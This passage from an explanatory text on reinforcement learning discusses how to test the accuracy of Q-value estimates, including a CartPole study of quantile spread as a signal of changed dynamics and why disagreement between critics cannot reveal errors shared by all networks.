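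The test should include actions the agent would not choose, because the network has probably had little data on them. The tester can force one such action and then let the greedy policy continue. If the values are much higher than the returns the agent gets, they may be inaccurate, but the agent may also be playing worse in the new environment than it could. To separate these two causes, the tester can train a new agent in that environment, as in the retraining tests on Atari.

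Training with several seeds shows whether a good result was luck. Anyone who then picks the best run should test it again on new episodes, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy value estimates does.

### Uncertainty as a warning

Measuring returns can be slow or dangerous, so it would be useful to detect bad values from the networks' own uncertainty. *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (Stan, 2025) tests one such signal on CartPole. The thesis uses QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the distribution of possible returns, and measures uncertainty as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of that distribution for the chosen action.

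Stan trained an agent with a pole length of 0.5, froze it, and tested it for 100 episodes at each of several lengths. These are the average distances over the second half of each episode:

| Pole length | Average distance between percentiles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.03 |

The signal rose more than tenfold when the pole was twice as long, but it fell for the longest poles, so it doesn't measure the size of the change. It also rose at a length of 0.1, where the agent still balanced the pole for the full 500 steps. It hardly changed for poles 10% shorter or longer. The agent kept balancing those poles, so the small response may be appropriate, but Stan did not check whether the values still matched the returns. The experiment used only one trained agent, so the signal might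 behave differently with another seed.

A frozen network can't detect a change in dynamics directly, because the pole's length is not one of its inputs. Its uncertainty rises only when the change leads the agent into states where the network's estimates are uncertain. In the slippery column game, the agent sees the same three squares as before, so the uncertainty in each square stays the same and gives no warning that the value of moving down from square 1 is now 17% too high.

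Disagreement between networks is another possible warning sign. Hussing and colleagues found that disagreement between two critics early in a run accounted for 77% of the variation across tasks in how much Q-values differed between seeds. This supports using two critics to find tasks where runs are likely to differ, but it doesn't show that their disagreement identifies the states in which a value is wrong.

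Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Write the value that network $i$ gives as the true value $q$ plus a shared error $c$ and an individual error $e_i$. The difference between two networks is then

$$Q_1 - Q_2 = (q + c + e_1) - (q + c + e_2) = e_1 - e_2.$$

An error shared by all the networks cancels when their values are compared, so the values can be close together and still be wrong. Suppose the true value is 50 and three networks give 69, 70 and 71. These values differ by at most 2, but all are too high by about 20. Adding more networks wouldn't help, because their average would stay near 70.

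When rewards are rare, both critics may give values near zero early in training, so their values match before either has learned anything. QED would then lower the temperature and stop exploring, so Hussing and colleagues had to set a minimum temperature to prevent this.

Networks trained with the same algorithm can also share errors for other reasons. The maximum in the target raises all their values, and networks that learn from the same data lack information about the same actions. After a change in dynamics, their values also all reflect the old environment. Even if 100 networks had learned the original values of the failing agent perfectly, they would all still give working a value of 100 after the chance of failure rose to 1%. Their disagreement would be zero, although each value would be almost 50 too high.
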